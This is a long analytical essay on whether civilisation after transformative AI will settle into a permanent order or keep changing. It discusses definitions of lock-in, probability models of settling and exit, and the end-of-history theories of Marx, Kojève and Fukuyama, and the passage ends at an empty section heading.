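# After transformative AI: will the long run settle into one lasting order or keep changing?

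## What would count as a settled order, and what as another transition?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This wording comes from a 2016 text by the writer Holden Karnofsky. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares it with three other definitions, one of which requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities rather than its effects. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A system that automated only scientific research might be transformative without being AGI, because it could remake society and still be worse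 than people at many other tasks.

Forecasts often assume that society will settle into a final order after transformative AI arrives. Should a forecast that reaches thousands or millions of years ahead assume this? Here, an order means who holds power, under what rules, and which values guide them. A settled order is one that will very probably last as long as the civilisation does, even if the civilisation itself may one day end, for instance when usable energy runs out.

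An order is settled if no further transition follows it, but not every change counts as a transition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that all transformative change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group would have the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity meets this condition because removing it now would probably kill people on a catastrophic scale, while an ordinary change of government does not. Even with this test, the number of transitions depends on how finely one divides history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite a count of five technological transformations since 1770, from coal and steam to computing, but they reserve the name "production revolution" for two events in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Someone who predicts "no further transitions" after transformative AI therefore needs to specify which kind of transition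 they mean.

### Five shapes the long run could take

Every civilisation might reach the same end, whatever its starting point. The spread of farming illustrates how this could happen. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi and his host discuss how farming spread because farming populations grew faster than hunter-gatherers and could outfight them. It spread even though it made life worse in several ways, and it could have done so without anyone wanting a world covered in farms. The example supports the idea that competition can push many societies in one direction, but farming was not a final state, so it remains open whether the push ever stops.

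Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that civilisations need not all reach the same end. If one immortal dictator held all power, for example, there would be no competition, and society could turn out in many ways depending on what the dictator happened to want. This example is weaker than it seems, because someone who believes in a single end can deny that such a dictator would ever arise. The paper also argues more broadly that future people will probably understand the evolutionary forces acting on them and could coordinate to resist them.

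Another possibility is path dependence, in which several long-run outcomes are possible and early events determine which one comes about. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which then cools and sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique of the book, lists its thesis of "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the contentious claims on which the argument rests. MacAskill's later essay for Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), adds the analogy of a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the ball while the wheel spins, yet it always ends in one slot. This analogy assumes that society has something like the friction that stops the wheel, which is the point in dispute.

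The proposed sources of friction have names that recur throughout the literature:

- A dominant institution, or singleton in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a single decision-making body at the highest level that no rival can overturn. It would have no outsiders to fear.
- Defence dominance, where holding territory or resources costs much less than seizing them, might give several powers the same security.
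- Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which people have invented all major technologies, so that no new invention can upset the arrangement.
- Value drift works the other way. It is unintended change over time in what an agent or institution aims at, and it could undo an order from within.

A third possibility is a lasting cycle of temporary phases. For example, a civilisation might repeatedly grow, exhaust the resources it depends on, collapse, and rebuild in much the same way.

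Open-ended change has no repeating cycle and no last stage. Bands of foragers gave way to kingdoms, and kingdoms to industrial states. Digital minds might run whatever comes next, and their successors might replace that with something nobody alive today could describe.

The remaining possibility is repeated lock-in, in which a series of orders each last a very long time and then give way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention a case that could begin such a series, in which values hold across a whole civilisation for a billion years, until it meets aliens. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson expects competition from expanding alien civilisations on roughly that timescale, even if one power comes to dominate Earth, and concludes that "forever" is not at issue. A meeting with aliens could end one very long order, but that does not show that the next would end too.

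Repeated lock-in is easy to mistake for a settled order. The hazard rate of an order is the chance per year that it ends, given that it has not ended yet. If the rate is a constant one in a million, the order has a 99 per cent chance of surviving any given ten thousand years, so it would look permanent by historical standards. But its chance of surviving ten million years is about one in 22,000. A settled order needs a hazard rate that is low enough, or falls fast enough, that the order is likely to last as long as the civilisation does.

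### What people mean by "lock-in"

Most of the argument about final orders uses the word "lock-in", but writers disagree about what it means. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes key aspects of a future as locked in when they are "almost impossible to change". He sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

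A ruling council could have the power to rewrite every law for a million years and never use it, because its members like things as they are. By Ord's definition, nothing would be locked in, since one vote could change everything. MacAskill regards such cases, where those in power could alter society but won't, as among the central ones that "lock-in" should cover. Finnveden and colleagues reject the definition for a related reason. It requires deciding whose options count, which is hard when the beings in question were built to dislike certain changes.

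Ord could fairly reply that "almost impossible" means only that the vote will not happen, given what the council members are like. He presumably needs a reading like this anyway, because one of his own categories is the "desired dystopia", a bad world that its inhabitants want. But this reading turns a claim about what people can do into one about what they will probably do.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by probability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some time if, before it, there was notable uncertainty about how the feature would turn out in the long run and, after it, far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial chance. They judge uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still cannot predict the weather or the exact DNA of future people. Under this definition, the council's society does count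 as locked in. They concede that the definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to hear a new one.

Under this definition, lock-in and a settled order can also each occur without the other. Lock-in may not be followed by a settled order. Finnveden and colleagues would still count a lock-in of values that eventually ends, if it lasts at least millions of years and makes a large difference to how good the future is. MacAskill describes another case, in which superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend makes either the United States or China the dominant world power. The form of government might then change dramatically many times, whichever country won, but which country won could still affect how well things go over the long run.

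An order can also settle without a lock-in. If competition or moral reflection drives every civilisation to the same end, a sufficiently informed observer would never have been uncertain about that end, so there would be no uncertainty for a lock-in to remove. Failing to find a moment of lock-in therefore does not show that the order will keep changing.

An alternative is to define lock-in by the resulting state, so that a society is locked in when its current state is very likely to persist. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes his essay, MacAskill notes that the mathematical counterpart is an absorbing state, which a process that moves randomly between states never leaves once it enters. He finds that this approach fails however one sets it up.

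- If the definition is too strict about what it takes for a state to persist, it excludes a society confined to boom and bust. That society is always moving from one state to another, and it is as trapped as any.
- If the definition is too loose, it takes in what MacAskill calls common-sense utopia, a happy and free world of many cultures in which science keeps advancing. Described vaguely enough, such a world stays "the same" for thousands of years, and hardly anyone would call it locked in.

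*Beyond Existential Risk* nonetheless returns to a definition of this kind, in which lock-in means that civilisation enters either a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave or that state's "basin of attraction", the range of conditions from which a system drifts towards it. Including the basin lets the definition cover societies that are still changing but already heading towards a definite state. It is less useful for cycles of boom and bust, which have no resting point to drift towards unless the whole cycle counts as a single state.

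MacAskill's own preference is to drop the word for most purposes and speak of "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if:

- it could easily not have occurred;
- it lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of the civilisation's life;
- it predictably changes how valuable the future is.

One reason he gives is that lock-in, as *AGI and Lock-in* defines it, is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, and no clear line marks where "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction begins. The other is that the term caused confusion when he circulated drafts and risked making people underestimate what they could achieve without fixing the future's course outright. *Here Are The Pathways*, written by someone who works on lock-in full time, grants that MacAskill's phrase may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is shorter.

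MacAskill's phrase is probably more useful for someone deciding what to work on, but it does not answer whether there is a last order. One country's dominance could have persistent effects in a world that never stops changing, and a final state that every civilisation reaches involves no path dependence. So it seems clearest to use "lock-in", as *AGI and Lock-in* does, for an event that narrows the range of outcomes, and "settled order" for an arrangement that lasts.

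### Amended laws, unamended rule

Boom and bust was a hard case because the society changes under one description and stays the same under another. This is true of every society, and *What is lock in*, a working paper from the group Formation Research, tries to handle it with error bounds. A feature is locked in if it stays constant, within some tolerance, from one time to a much later one. The Pyramids of Giza have been locked in for about 4,500 years on this definition, even though stones and sand have shifted. The paper leaves the tolerance to be chosen case by case. That is honest, but most of the difficulty sits in the choice. (The pyramids also outlasted the state that built them, so a great deal can change around a locked-in feature.)

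Is a political order settled if its laws keep changing but the rule for changing them does not? Suppose a constitution has one hundred articles, and every ten years the citizens replace one, picked in effect at random. The amendment rule is separate from the hundred articles and never changes. After a thousand years and one hundred amendments, about 37 of the original articles survive on average. After ten thousand years, the chance that even one survives is below 0.5%.

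The order is plainly not settled in its laws, since an observer who knew the first constitution would know next to nothing about the text in force ten thousand years later. Its procedure, however, has been settled since the citizens adopted the rule. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this mixture. They write that an institution can be stable in the face of everything except certain people's decisions, and they think it might be good to build one that is open only to endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

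The rule may also limit the content of laws more than it appears to. If an amendment needs the consent of every province, laws that hurt one province will rarely pass in any century, so the laws will keep changing only within fixed limits. If the rule permits citizens to amend the rule itself, but they never do, then the procedure is easy to change by Ord's standard but settled by any standard based on what will actually happen, as in the case of the idle council.

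Whether a society counts as settled depends on the level of detail used to describe it. Any society is settled if all that must stay the same is that "some people live under some rules", and none is if every detail must. A claim about a final order is therefore vague unless it specifies that level. MacAskill cares mainly about whether values persist, including values that include a way to revise themselves, and much less about whether a particular ruler or regime does. Karnofsky's examples of what might be fixed are instead who is in power and which religions or ideologies dominate. A forecast could easily be right about one of these features and wrong about another.

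### Two maps of the possibilities

*AGI and Lock-in* opens with five claims about what will happen to intelligent life over the next millions or trillions of years. In paraphrase:

- **A.** Humanity will almost certainly be extinct within a million years.
- **B.** Darwinian pressure will spread life through the stars and rapidly shape it for maximal reproduction.
- **C.** Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
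- **D.** The future stays deeply uncertain. At no point will anyone be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.
- **E.** Many features of society can be made stable for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms, so that what happens early decides what lasts.

The authors argue for E because they think AGI would make very durable institutions technically possible. E is a claim about feasibility, and they acknowledge that the world might still tend strongly towards one of the others. They think D is unlikely, but say one could reasonably argue for any of the outcomes in A, B and C.

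Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* describes three kinds of future that could follow an explosion of science and technology. In full discretionary lock-in, a government or coalition indefinitely fixes whatever properties it likes for its society. With predictable competitive dynamics, military rivalry continues, and the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings eventually populate most of the galaxy. True dynamism is a future of real freedom in which important events stay unpredictable.

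| Shape of the long run | Claims in *AGI and Lock-in* | Karnofsky's category |
|---|---|---|
| One end from any starting point | A, B, C | Predictable competition |
| One of several ends, fixed early | E | Discretionary lock-in |
| Repeating cycle | none | none |
| Open-ended change | D | True dynamism |
| Repeated lock-in | none | none |

Whether two of these futures count as settled depends on the level of detail. Predictable competition leads to a single end in what kind of beings there will be and what they want, but control of particular star systems could change hands indefinitely. Karnofsky suggests that people might have to preserve true dynamism deliberately, with measures that block the other two futures and enforce some diversity and even randomness. Those measures would have to last, so events would remain open while the ground rules were settled, much like the constitution with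 its fixed amendment rule. Adopting the measures could itself be a lock-in event.

I think the two empty rows matter more than the disputed placements, and Karnofsky's definitions show why one of those rows is empty. He uses "lock-in" for arrangements that hold indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years, and "dynamism" for change over decades, centuries or millennia. An order that lasts five million years and is then replaced by another fits neither description. *AGI and Lock-in* does leave room for such an order, since it counts values as locked in even if the lock-in ends after millions of years, but none of its five opening claims describes a future made up of a series of such orders.

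## Does enough time make settling inevitable?

Even if one long-lived order follows another, one of them could be the last. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* briefly gives the simplest reason to expect this. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, then given enough years it will almost certainly enter one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard this as a solid reason to expect society to stabilise "some features of itself" eventually, though they don't claim it will stabilise all of them.

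Let h be the yearly chance. A society gets through one year without settling with probability 1 − h, and through t years with probability (1 − h)^t, so the chance that it has settled by then is 1 − (1 − h)^t. If h is 0.1%, this comes to about 63% after 1,000 years and over 99.99% after 10,000. A smaller h only postpones the result. At one in a million per year, society takes a million years to reach the same 63%, which is still short compared with the trillions of years that life in space might last. (These rates are illustrations, as are all the rates in the examples that follow. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

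Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two kinds of society. A society that opposes lock-in has to keep opposing it, and the longer it lasts, the more chances it has to change its mind, while one that favours lock-in might need only a few years to establish an order that lasts indefinitely. He also argues that digital people, meaning minds that run as software, could live much faster than humans, so they might experience a great deal of time before this century ends. But that speed could also hasten whatever brings orders down. If all events ran a thousand times faster, an order that would have lasted 10,000 years would last ten. Karnofsky is "far from confident" in his thinking about lock-in.

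Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. At least one possible order is an absorbing state, which society would never leave.
2. Society can always still reach such an order, whatever has happened before.
3. The yearly chance of entering one stays the same, or at least doesn't shrink too fast.
4. The civilisation lasts long enough for the chances to add up.

The essayist Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, pictures a golf ball that rolls around a course at random until it drops into a hole and stays there. But he notes that the ball might never fall in, something might knock it out again, or the whole course might be destroyed.

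### If the yearly chance shrinks

Suppose that the yearly chance of settling starts at 0.1% and then falls by 1% of itself every year, to 0.099% in the second year and about 0.098% in the third. Over all of time these chances add up to only 10%, and the probability that society ever settles is about 9.5%. Nearly all of that probability falls within the first five centuries, so a society still unsettled after that would almost certainly never settle.

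If the yearly chances of settling are independent and each is below one, society is certain to settle eventually when they add up to infinity, and has some chance of never settling when they add up to a finite number. If h is the chance of settling in a given year, the chance of not settling that year is 1 − h, which is never larger than e^(−h), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying these limits together shows that the chance that society is still unsettled is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the chances so far. If S grows without limit, this shrinks to zero. If S stays finite, the chances after some year add up to less than a half, so the chance of settling after that year is also less than a half. Society also has some chance of reaching that year unsettled, because each earlier chance is below one, so there is some chance that it never settles.

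Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) applies the same condition to civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover. In each cycle, the civilisation has some chance of dying out or reaching a much higher level of technology. Unless that chance falls to zero fast enough, he writes, the pattern ends with probability one. For the cycle to continue for ever, it would need a cause of collapse that no advanced civilisation could overcome and that never killed everyone. The argument from time therefore counts against endless cycles too, although a civilisation that escapes a cycle may still not settle.

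The table shows the probability that society has settled by various dates under four rules for the yearly chance of settling, each starting at about 0.1%.

| Chance of settling in year t | By 1,000 years | By 10,000 years | By a million years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 63% | over 99.99% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 1 in (1,000 + t) | 50% | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1,000 in (1,000 + t)² | 39% | 60% | 63% | 63% |
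| 0.1%, falling by 1% of itself a year | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Suppose the yearly chance of settling after t years is 1 in (1,000 + t). After a thousand years, it has fallen to 0.05%. If the yearly chance is instead 1,000 in (1,000 + t)², it has fallen to 0.025% by then. People living then could not tell which formula was right by watching events, but under the first, settling is certain to happen eventually, while under the second there is a 37% chance that it never happens.

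The chance of settling might shrink for ordinary reasons. A society could learn how lock-in happens and get better at preventing it, or power could spread too widely for anyone to gather it again. Finnveden and colleagues mention that independent groups could send waves of colonists in different directions, after which a single body might never again be able to coordinate them all. The golf course might also have no edge, so the ball could keep drifting away from the hole. If the ball moves one step towards the hole 40% of the time and one step away 60% of the time, its chance of ever reaching the hole is two in three when it starts one step away, but about 1.7% when it starts ten steps away. Open-ended change could work like this if each new stage made permanence harder to achieve.

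*AGI and Lock-in* replies that if many stable states don't seem too unlikely today, but society later reaches a point where all of them are very unlikely and will permanently remain so, then "at least some minimal stabilization" has already happened. The colonists are an example, since Finnveden and colleagues count the permanent loss of global coordination as itself a lock-in event. The reply also explains why temporary safeguards aren't enough to keep a society open forever. If safeguards against lock-in kept lapsing for a century at a time, and the earlier 0.1% chance returned during each lapse, the chances would again add up to infinity.

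The reply seems right, but it may not establish much. It could be permanently true that nobody rules everyone, even while rulers, laws and values all keep changing. People who forecast a settled order usually mean more than that. The reply also depends on the assumption that stable states exist, so it doesn't rule out a succession of orders that all eventually end.

### If every order can end

Suppose society has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of entering a long-lived order and, once in one, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of leaving it. On average, it waits 1,000 years to enter an order and stays for 10,000. In the long run, it therefore spends 10,000 of every 11,000 years, or about 91% of its time, in some long-lived order. Over a million years, it passes through about 90 of them.

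This is repeated lock-in. Someone born at a random date would very probably be born into a long-lived order. On average, that order would already have lasted 10,000 years and would last another 10,000, because the exit rate doesn't depend on the order's age. More durable orders would make the cycle longer but wouldn't end it. With an exit rate of one in a million a year, society would spend 99.9% of its time in long-lived orders and still go through about a thousand of them in a billion years.

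If a fixed chance of entering a lasting order makes entry certain given enough time, a fixed chance of leaving it makes exit certain too. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on an AI that repeatedly modifies itself without proving that each change is correct. Each modification carries an independent chance of failure, so Yudkowsky considers the AI "guaranteed" to go wrong within a billion of them. (That depends on the size of the chance. At one in a billion per modification, the probability of failure by then is only 63%.) Anyone who assumes a fixed chance of entry and no chance of exit needs a reason for treating the two differently. Institutions run by AI might supply one if they could keep reducing their own risk of failure. But Tomasik points out that people can edit a computer's goals far more easily than a brain's, so AGI might make goals drift faster unless there is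 a vigorous effort to preserve them.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom says that humanity cannot come back from extinction but could fall back from what he calls a posthuman condition, in which technology has radically changed human life. He suggests that the yearly chance of falling back might decline as colonies spread and humanity gets past the most dangerous inventions. He doesn't estimate how quickly it would decline, and the table shows how much depends on that rate.

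The original argument works even if only some orders are permanent. Suppose that 99 in 100 long-lived orders have an exit rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, and that one in 100 never ends. Society then takes about 1.1 million years to reach a permanent order, after going through 99 temporary ones on average. One kind of permanent order is therefore enough, as long as society always keeps some chance of ending up in it. A long history of failed orders would also be weaker evidence against a permanent one than it looks. In this example, 90 failures in a row would happen about 40% of the time.

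### Lock-in escape velocity

In the models so far, society enters an order in a single year. MacAskill describes a more gradual route in his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*. The leaders of a new world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, and then use the 20 to secure a further 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders could also increase their control along the way, first securing only their own position and later locking in particular laws.

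Finnveden and colleagues had already explained why a gradual process is easier to start. At the beginning, the group in power doesn't have to do everything that stability requires, have all the technology, or know what it wants to make permanent. There might then be no single date on which values became locked in. MacAskill infers that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to hold power indefinitely, and he thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. He even allows that the founders of the United States may have done it, if their liberal values, which have already lasted over 250 years, shape institutions that AGI enforces. If each period is twice as long as the one before, starting with 10, 20 and 40 years, though, 250 years only reaches into the fifth period.

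Whether escape velocity leads to a settled order depends on what probability "very likely" stands for in each term. If terms start at ten years and double each time, a government that survives n terms has ruled for 10 × (2^n − 1) years, so it reaches a million years during its 17th term. With a 5% risk of losing power per term, its chance of completing 17 terms is 0.95^17, or about 42%. If every term lasted ten years, the same risk would leave it a 0.6% chance of lasting even 1,000 years.

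Still, the 42% keeps falling, to about 25% at a billion years and 15% at a trillion, and it tends to zero. Each term is twice as long as the one before, so the risk per year halves from one term to the next. But every term still carries a 5% risk and the terms never end, so the risks add up to infinity.

The result changes if the leaders become more likely to survive each whole term, not just each year. If the risk is 5% in the first term and halves every term after that, to 2.5% in the second and 1.25% in the third, the risks add up to 10%, and the government has about a 90% chance of surviving forever.

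Between these two cases, whether a government would last for ever is a poor guide to how long it will last. Suppose the risk of falling is 5% in the first term, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. These risks add up to infinity, so the government is certain to fall eventually, but it has about an 81% chance of lasting a trillion years. If the civilisation itself ends before then, a government like this comes close to being a settled order.

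If each attempt at escape velocity had a 90% chance of lasting for ever, society would need only about 1.1 attempts on average to settle. If every attempt instead faced the steady 5% risk, none would last for ever. Half would end within about 160,000 years, though a few would last for billions of years.

A society could use the same method to stay open. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), also by MacAskill, describes a scenario in which the leading country in AI pauses development for one month, during which its leaders might decide that they need a second month, and then several more. In another example, a global convention has one month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, and instead adopts one that lasts for a year. MacAskill wants people to have as long as they need to reflect before they decide, rather than to stay undecided forever. But the method weakens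 Karnofsky's comparison between the two kinds of society. A society that opposes lock-in doesn't have to face the same risk every year, because it too can use a short period of safety to secure a longer one. If its risk of locking in too early started at 5% and halved each term, it would have about a 90% chance of avoiding that outcome for good.

### Unknown rates and finite time

None of these calculations shows that a permanent order is possible. The only absorbing state that a civilisation can be sure of is its own end, and the formula for entering an absorbing state applies to that as much as to any political order. (Even extinction may not be final for the Earth. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, some other species would probably rebuild civilisation.)

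A society may therefore end before it settles. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of settling each year and a one-in-100,000 chance of ending. The probability that it settles first is about 9%. If its chance of settling is one in 1,000 a year instead, that probability is about 99%. So a forecaster needs to compare the two rates and can't just assume that the society will last long enough to settle.

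The forecaster doesn't know either rate. *AGI and Lock-in* separates this ignorance from the chances themselves. Finnveden and colleagues would call an institution 50% likely to be very stable if they thought there was a 50% chance that their imagined observer of millions of civilisations would expect it to last. The same approach works for the rate of settling. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to permanent orders being impossible, and 50% to society having a 0.1% chance of entering one each year. If we ignore the risk that the civilisation ends, their probability that society ever settles is 50%, and allowing more time can't raise it.

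If 1,000 years pass without settling, they should also lower their probability that permanent orders are possible from 50% to about 27%. After 10,000 years, it should be below 0.01%. Their estimate of the chance of settling in the next year also falls, although the rate doesn't fall under either hypothesis. Spreading belief over many possible rates has a similar effect. If someone's beliefs about a constant rate follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1%, their forecast matches the table's row for 1 in (1,000 + t), with a 50% probability of settling by 1,000 years and 91% by 10,000.

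Human history provides little of this evidence. If AGI makes permanent orders feasible, they had little or no chance of forming before it, so their absence from history is almost no evidence about the rate at which they would form afterwards. Records of how long past states lasted are more direct evidence about exit, but only for orders that humans ran.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens. They are more confident that such stability should be given a probability of at least 20%. A forecaster who thinks there is exactly a 20% chance that such a society is possible cannot give a higher probability that one will exist, however long a civilisation has to build it.

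## What have theories of history said about final stages and cycles?

A theory of history might help show whether a permanent order is possible, which arithmetic can't do. Such a theory identifies what causes one order to give way to another, so we can ask whether that cause would ever stop operating. Hegel and Marx each thought the cause he identified would eventually stop. Others, from Polybius in the second century BC to the contemporary researcher Peter Turchin, have described causes that renew themselves, so that societies keep returning to earlier conditions.

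### Why conflict might run out

In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Karl Marx traces historical change to how people produce what they live on. Every society has productive forces, meaning its tools, skills and knowledge, and relations of production, meaning who owns and controls those forces. The relations at first help the forces grow but later hold them back, and a revolution then replaces them with relations that suit the new forces better. Marx lists the Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois modes of production as stages. He considers capitalism the last stage to rest on class conflict, and says its end will close the "prehistory" of human society.

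Tools and skills would presumably keep improving in a classless society, but Marx thought this would not cause more revolutions. In his view, societies need revolutions only because a ruling class defends relations of production that have outlived their use. Without classes, nobody would have an interest in defending them, so society could adjust peacefully. He wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that once classes are gone, social evolution will no longer take the form of political revolution. His final stage therefore has a settled class structure, but most other things about it can still change.

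The Yugoslav politician Milovan Djilas, who had helped to run a communist state, objected in *The New Class* (1957) that officials who control state property become a new ruling class. Marxists can reply that the revolutions of the twentieth century came too early. Marx wrote in his preface that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and Russia in 1917 was still mostly agrarian. This reply is consistent with what Marx wrote, but it leaves his last stage without an example. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002), in a talk on his book *Our Posthuman Future*, gave a reason to doubt that there will ever be one. He argued that Marx assumed people can feel unlimited altruism towards their whole species, whereas they mostly favour relatives and a narrow circle of friends. If so, groups with their own interests to defend would probably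 form again in any classless society.

Marx took the idea that history has an end from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who thought the conflicts that drive history exist first in people's ideas. Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught an influential seminar on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, focused on the conflict that arises because people want others to recognise their worth. In his account, history begins when two people fight for dominance. The loser becomes a slave and gets no recognition. The winner isn't satisfied either, because his recognition comes from someone he considers less than human, as Fukuyama explained to the writer Yascha Mounk in 2026. The problem goes away only when people recognise one another as equals and the law protects that equality.

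Kojève thought that the French Revolution had established this principle, and he dated the end of history to 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia at the Battle of Jena. Fukuyama (1989), in *Have We Reached the End of History?*, describes the "universal homogeneous state" that Kojève expected to spread from there. This state would meet all human needs, leave no large question to fight over, and rely more on economic administrators than on generals or philosophers. In keeping with this view, Kojève gave up teaching after the Second World War and worked as a European official until his death in 1968.

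Kojève argued that the upheavals after 1806, including two world wars, extended the principles of the Revolution to more places and people, for example by ending slavery and giving women the vote, but did not improve on the principles themselves. One could say this about almost any upheaval. His claim would fail only if some new principle satisfied people better than equal recognition does, and he gives no date by which the absence of such a principle would support his claim. Fukuyama thinks Kojève chose 1806 playfully.

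### Fukuyama's two causes

Fukuyama's essay *The End of History?* (1989) revived Kojève's claim as the Cold War was ending. It suggests that liberal democracy may be "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution". To test this, Fukuyama looks for needs that liberal societies can't meet but some other system could, which he calls contradictions. Fascism had offered national community, but it lost its appeal after its defeat in 1945. Communism had offered to end the conflict between capital and labour, which he thought the West had largely resolved. That left religion and nationalism. He thought that an Islamic state appealed little to non-Muslims, and that most nationalist movements wanted independence from some other group but had no full programme for organising a society.

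He expected wars and terrorism to continue. His forecast didn't require every country to become liberal, only that the others stop claiming to represent a higher form of society. He therefore predicted a settled order in political ideals and left almost everything else open.

*The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) says more about causes, the first of which is natural science. In *After the "end of history"*, a 2006 afterword, Fukuyama explains that science accumulates because people don't periodically forget what they have discovered, so the age of the steam engine can't turn back into the age of the plough. Better technology makes countries richer, and nearly everyone wants that. Above an income of roughly $6,000 per person, a country is likely to have an educated public and a middle class that owns property, and these people start to demand a say in government.

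The second cause is the desire for recognition, which Fukuyama calls *thymos*, after Plato. He told Mounk that communist states provided jobs and health care but denied their citizens any part in governing, which he thinks people resented most. He divides thymos into *isothymia*, the wish for equal respect, and *megalothymia*, the wish to be recognised as superior. A liberal democracy can satisfy the first through equal rights but can only redirect the second, for instance into business. If citizens are rich enough and their rights are secure, most of them have no reason to want a different system.

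China is the hardest case for this account. The Long Now Foundation's *Democracy versus Culture*, a summary of a talk Fukuyama gave in 2007, already describes the step from growth to democracy as less direct and reliable than the step from science to growth. In 2026 he told Mounk that China had disproved the argument that a growing middle class brings democracy. The country became a middle-class society years ago, and he sees no great demand there for political opening, though he allows that repression may be hiding it. He still defends his account, arguing that China's system would be hard to copy elsewhere and may not satisfy its own people once growth slows. He says he would accept that he was wrong if China leads the world in another fifty years, or even in a generation, while the United States decays.

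That test could refute the claim that liberal democracy has no serious rival, but it could not show that any order is final, because the system that is ahead in fifty years might still be overtaken over the next few centuries.

Fukuyama considers the internal problems of liberal democracy a more serious objection to his thesis than any foreign rival. He told Mounk that this objection has become much more plausible since 1989, because many Americans now reject liberal ideas even though their country is materially comfortable. He distinguishes problems that come from outside, such as a pandemic, from problems that liberalism itself creates. If liberalism is creating the present unrest, then on Hegel's theory the unrest should eventually produce another order. Fukuyama's 1989 essay ended with the guess that centuries of boredom might "get history started once again".

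### Can history end while science continues?

In 1999 Fukuyama conceded a different weakness. His essay "Second Thoughts", quoted in the Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again*, says that history "cannot come to an end as long as modern natural science has no end". His argument that liberal democracy could be the final order depended on its suiting human nature. Earlier attempts to make a new kind of person, from propaganda to labour camps, failed because they could not overcome human nature, but genetic engineering and drugs might succeed. The resulting beings might need a different political order, and a "posthuman history" would begin. In his 2002 talk he added that if rich parents could buy genetic advantages for their children, people might no longer be similar enough for equal rights to seem justified.

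The biologist E. O. Wilson replied that moral objections would probably stop people from going beyond gene therapy and minor enhancements. But those objections could keep history at an end only if they held in every country for as long as the technology existed. The social theorist Robin Fox complained that Fukuyama was generalising from a few thousand years, a tiny part of the human past. His point seems stronger, and it counts against most of the theories discussed here, including those that predict cycles.

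Fukuyama has since broadened that concession. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* (2025), he told the podcaster Joseph Walker that technology in general drives history, so political forms will stop changing only if technology does. He said that nineteenth-century industry concentrated power and that the internet has destroyed the shared facts that democracies need.

The broad version is harder to defend than the 1999 version. The 1989 essay claimed that the basic principles of political organisation had not advanced very far since 1806. Railways, electricity, nuclear weapons and computers all arrived in that period. If the essay was right, an order can keep its principles through nearly two centuries of rapid invention. The 1999 version can explain this, since none of those inventions changed human nature. So continuing science may allow new orders to arise, but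 it does not have to produce them.

Science could also bring history to a worse end. Fukuyama told Walker that compliance is an obvious target for genetic engineering, since all societies want people who follow rules and don't cause trouble. If the subjects of a despotism no longer wanted respect, it would be free of the conflict over recognition that Kojève put at the centre of history, even though it recognised nobody as an equal.

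A similar problem arises if some of the citizens or rulers are AIs. In *Liberalism in the Age of AI*, Kanev (2025) asks whether classical liberalism depends on features of human nature that AI may alter. Walker asked Fukuyama which political order would suit a society made up only of AIs without thymos, and Fukuyama answered that there will never be one. Fukuyama mostly refuses to forecast AI's political effects, arguing that Edison could not have foreseen the uses of electricity, but he suspects that people will eventually let machines make life-and-death decisions. He doubts that a superintelligence could design a better system than liberal democracy, because political judgement depends on local circumstances and nobody wants to give up power.

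Fukuyama's recent columns are also sceptical about the speed of change. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), he argues that AI can't build a new society by itself. Another column, in the magazine Persuasion, gives the example of Hyderabad and Dhaka, which struggle to supply water even though engineers know what an efficient water system looks like. These are reasons to expect a slow transition, but they have little bearing on whether any transition will be the last.

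If technology matured to the point where nothing important remained to invent, Fukuyama's condition for an end of history would hold. But people might still be bored or want to dominate one another, and the classic theories of cycles describe causes of change that don't depend on new technology.

### Causes that renew themselves

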